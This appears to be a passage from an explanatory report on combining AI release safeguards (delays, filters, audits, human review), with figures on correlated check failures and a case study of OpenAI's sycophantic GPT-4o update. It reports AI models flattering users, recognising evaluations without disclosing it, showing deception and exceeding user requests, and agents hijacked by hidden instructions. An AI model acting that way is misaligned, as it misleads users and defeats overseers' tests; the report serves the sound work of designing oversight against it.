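| Human review | Mistakes and unauthorised actions | Many experiments, with mixed results | Reviewers approve almost everything | Speed and wages | Yes, where the organisation using the model keeps a reviewer |

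Human review can continue after an irreversible release because it depends on whoever uses the model. A hospital that has downloaded a model can still have a doctor check its answers, but a criminal using the same model won't arrange for such a review.

### Where one strategy can replace another

A developer can use wider filters instead of a longer delay, as Anthropic did with the safety margin in Claude Fable 5. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as the withheld Claude Mythos Preview, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

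Checking who users are can then replace some of the filtering. Anthropic has introduced a verification programme that gives life science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. The company no longer has to guess the purpose of every request from these users, but someone could steal their accounts.

Human approval can also allow an earlier release. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends 1% of payments to the wrong account, and three more months of development would cut this to 0.4%. A clerk who catches 60% of the wrong payments achieves the same reduction today. But the bank has to pay the clerk for as long as the agent stays this unreliable, and the clerk will also stop some correct payments and may catch fewer wrong ones over time. Approval therefore works better as a temporary measure than as a permanent substitute for a better agent.

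None of these substitutions works against someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it, because that person can leave out the filter, the identity check and the human reviewer.

### Where one strategy needs another

Delaying a release does little good if nobody tests or repairs anything in the meantime, and tests and audits take time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributes gaps in the evidence about safeguards partly to how fast developers build and release models, which makes realistic testing difficult. Even the most basic of the four levels of audit takes at least a few weeks, too long to fit into the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6.

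An audit also needs someone who can act on its findings. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government used its power to restrict the model. Most outside evaluators have no such backing, and the Belfer Center found no public record of a proportionate response to 86% of their most serious findings.

The person with authority also has to hear about the problem in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which is about AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends agreeing in advance which alarm triggers which response, and how quickly. For a bank's agent, an alarm about unusual transfers could freeze them at once instead of sending an email that someone reads days later.

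Human review works better when combined with testing and auditing. Tests can show which kinds of action tend to go wrong, so that reviewers see only those. An auditor can plant errors to find out whether reviewers read what they approve.

### How much three checks catch

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that each can catch problems the others miss. It works less well when the safeguards miss the same problems.

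Suppose a developer's tests, an outside audit and a human reviewer each miss 20% of dangers. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that 5% of dangers escape all three checks for a shared reason, while each check still misses 20% overall. Each check then misses 15 of the other 95 dangers in every 100, or about 15.8% of them. If those failures are independent, the share that gets through is:

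0.05 + 0.95 × (0.15/0.95)³ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%

That is almost seven times as many.

| Number of checks | Dangers missed if failures are independent | Dangers missed if 5% escape every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |

Adding a fourth check that misses the same dangers as the first three barely helps. A much worse check that misses half of all dangers, independently of the others, would cut the share that gets through from 5.4% to 2.7%. A developer with three good but similar checks should therefore look for one that misses different dangers, even if it isn't very good.

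*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar recommendation for research on making AI models safe. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques, mostly ways of training a model, and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai based these ratings on argument rather than experiments and call them highly uncertain. They add that developers should build and release dangerous systems more cautiously if their safety techniques tend to fail together, which is a reason to slow down even when every check looks good.

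### Why checks fail together

Checks can miss the same dangers because they use the same test data. If an auditor reruns the developer's questions, both will miss any danger those questions leave out. A shared deadline can have the same effect. When training finishes late, company and outside testers may both drop their slowest experiments, and the people deciding on the launch won't have those results.

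The model itself can also mislead both internal and external testers if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

The best measurements concern AI models that judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

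Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with this formula:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

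Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of these errors are debatable. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges when choosing the better of two answers, which is much closer to what automated graders do in safety tests. Human raters were more independent, scoring 4.0 to 5.8 on the sentence tasks.

Using an AI judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make especially similar errors, but that accurate models also make similar errors, whoever developed them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for making decisions and found that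 both tended to be wrong in the same places, so switching to a different type of judge didn't help much.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when companies use similar AI models to write, defend and test software, one model can introduce a flaw that the others also fail to detect. Having people check a sample of the work is expensive, but their mistakes are more likely to differ from the models'.

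### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable, or "sycophantic". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

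The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

#### What the tests missed

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

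Before launch, OpenAI tested the model's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and some high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the update, but people tend to like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. Training on users' approval had helped make GPT-4o flattering, so an A/B test that also relied on their approval had the same blind spot.

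#### What people noticed, and why OpenAI launched anyway

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

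Most of these employees are unnamed, and OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague, so it's hard to know how clear the warning was. In both accounts, though, OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the share of people returning every day or week had become an important measure at the company, and that this version did well on it.

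Human review of each answer couldn't have made up for that decision, because the only person who reads every answer in a private chat is the user. Someone who has just been told their business idea is brilliant is a poor judge of whether the model is flattering them.

#### What a longer trial or an outsider might have caught

The A/B test was already a limited release. Running it longer with the same measures might have strengthened the case for launching, because users kept coming back. A better trial would have asked people what they thought of the answers. The public began complaining almost immediately, so a week of written comments from a few thousand volunteers would probably have exposed the flattery.

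Slower harms, such as emotional dependence, would have been harder to find. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its leaders had also received an earlier warning in March, when people sent them puzzling emails saying that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

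An outside evaluator would have had both a standard on sycophancy and a way to test for it. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In August 2025, four months after the withdrawal, the two companies published evaluations of each other's models that covered sycophancy, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

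But OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so outsiders had little reason to test it. OpenAI also released the update despite its own experts' doubts. It might have done the same with an outside evaluator's findings, unless the evaluator could block the launch or at least publish a warning.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also said it would announce even subtle updates.

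Withdrawing the update didn't remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from March that Sam Altman also considered sycophantic. Going back further would have removed improvements in maths, science and coding.

Competition soon pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, but many users missed GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI brought the older model back for paying customers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

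There is some evidence that the promise lasted. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI had previously tracked behaviour problems like these more to measure progress than to decide whether to stop a launch. But deception in a model that can act by itself is much more alarming than flattery, so OpenAI might have cancelled the release even without the lesson of GPT-4o.

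### Matching the mixture to the situation

The following recommendations are judgements. Most of the evidence concerns one strategy at a time, so it can't show which combination is best.

For a routine update, a few days of automated tests and a small staged release should usually be enough, because the developer can restore the old version if something goes wrong. The developer should keep several older versions ready, in case the previous one has the same fault. The tests should cover how the model responds to people as well as what it can do, and early users should have a way to explain what they dislike. A full audit of every update would take far more time than it is worth, but a yearly audit could check whether the company follows its launch rules. If expert testers object, the update is no longer routine, and someone outside the product team should decide whether to launch it.

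When a model has a new dangerous capability, a delay of weeks or months is easier to justify. The delay should start with the company's own use of the model, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders should test the safeguards and check the internal controls. If the danger is hacking, defenders should get early access. If it is biological weapons, which nobody can patch, broad filters and access for verified researchers make more sense. The developer should say what result would end the delay, and should reconsider the delay if a rival releases an equally capable model.

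Developers have to do almost all the safety work before an open-weight release. Testers should retrain the model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse techniques meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the original training data looks more durable, but developers have to do that before they train the model.

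CFG's *Beyond the binary* argues that developers have options between fully open and fully closed models. One reasonable compromise is to offer the model through the developer's own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. An outside evaluator should review the decision to publish while the developer can still cancel it. If equally dangerous open models already exist, a long delay is probably not worthwhile.

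**An agent in a hospital or bank.** The hospital or bank can stage the release itself, however the developer released the agent. For the first few weeks, the agent could propose actions while staff do the work as usual, which would show how often it is wrong on real cases. After that, people should approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as a drug order or a large transfer to a new account. Automated checks and random samples can cover the rest, because reviewers who see everything soon stop reading carefully.

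The reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. A doctor who reads only the agent's summary won't notice an allergy that the summary leaves out, so the doctor should also see the patient's record. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the general reason, which is that one corrupted source shouldn't be able to defeat every safeguard.

Some limits should also be outside the agent's control. An email or document can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, which suggest that such attacks succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. Newer models may resist them better, but a bank shouldn't have to rely on that. Its payment system can refuse any transfer above a set amount unless a second person approves it, and a hijacked agent can't raise that limit.
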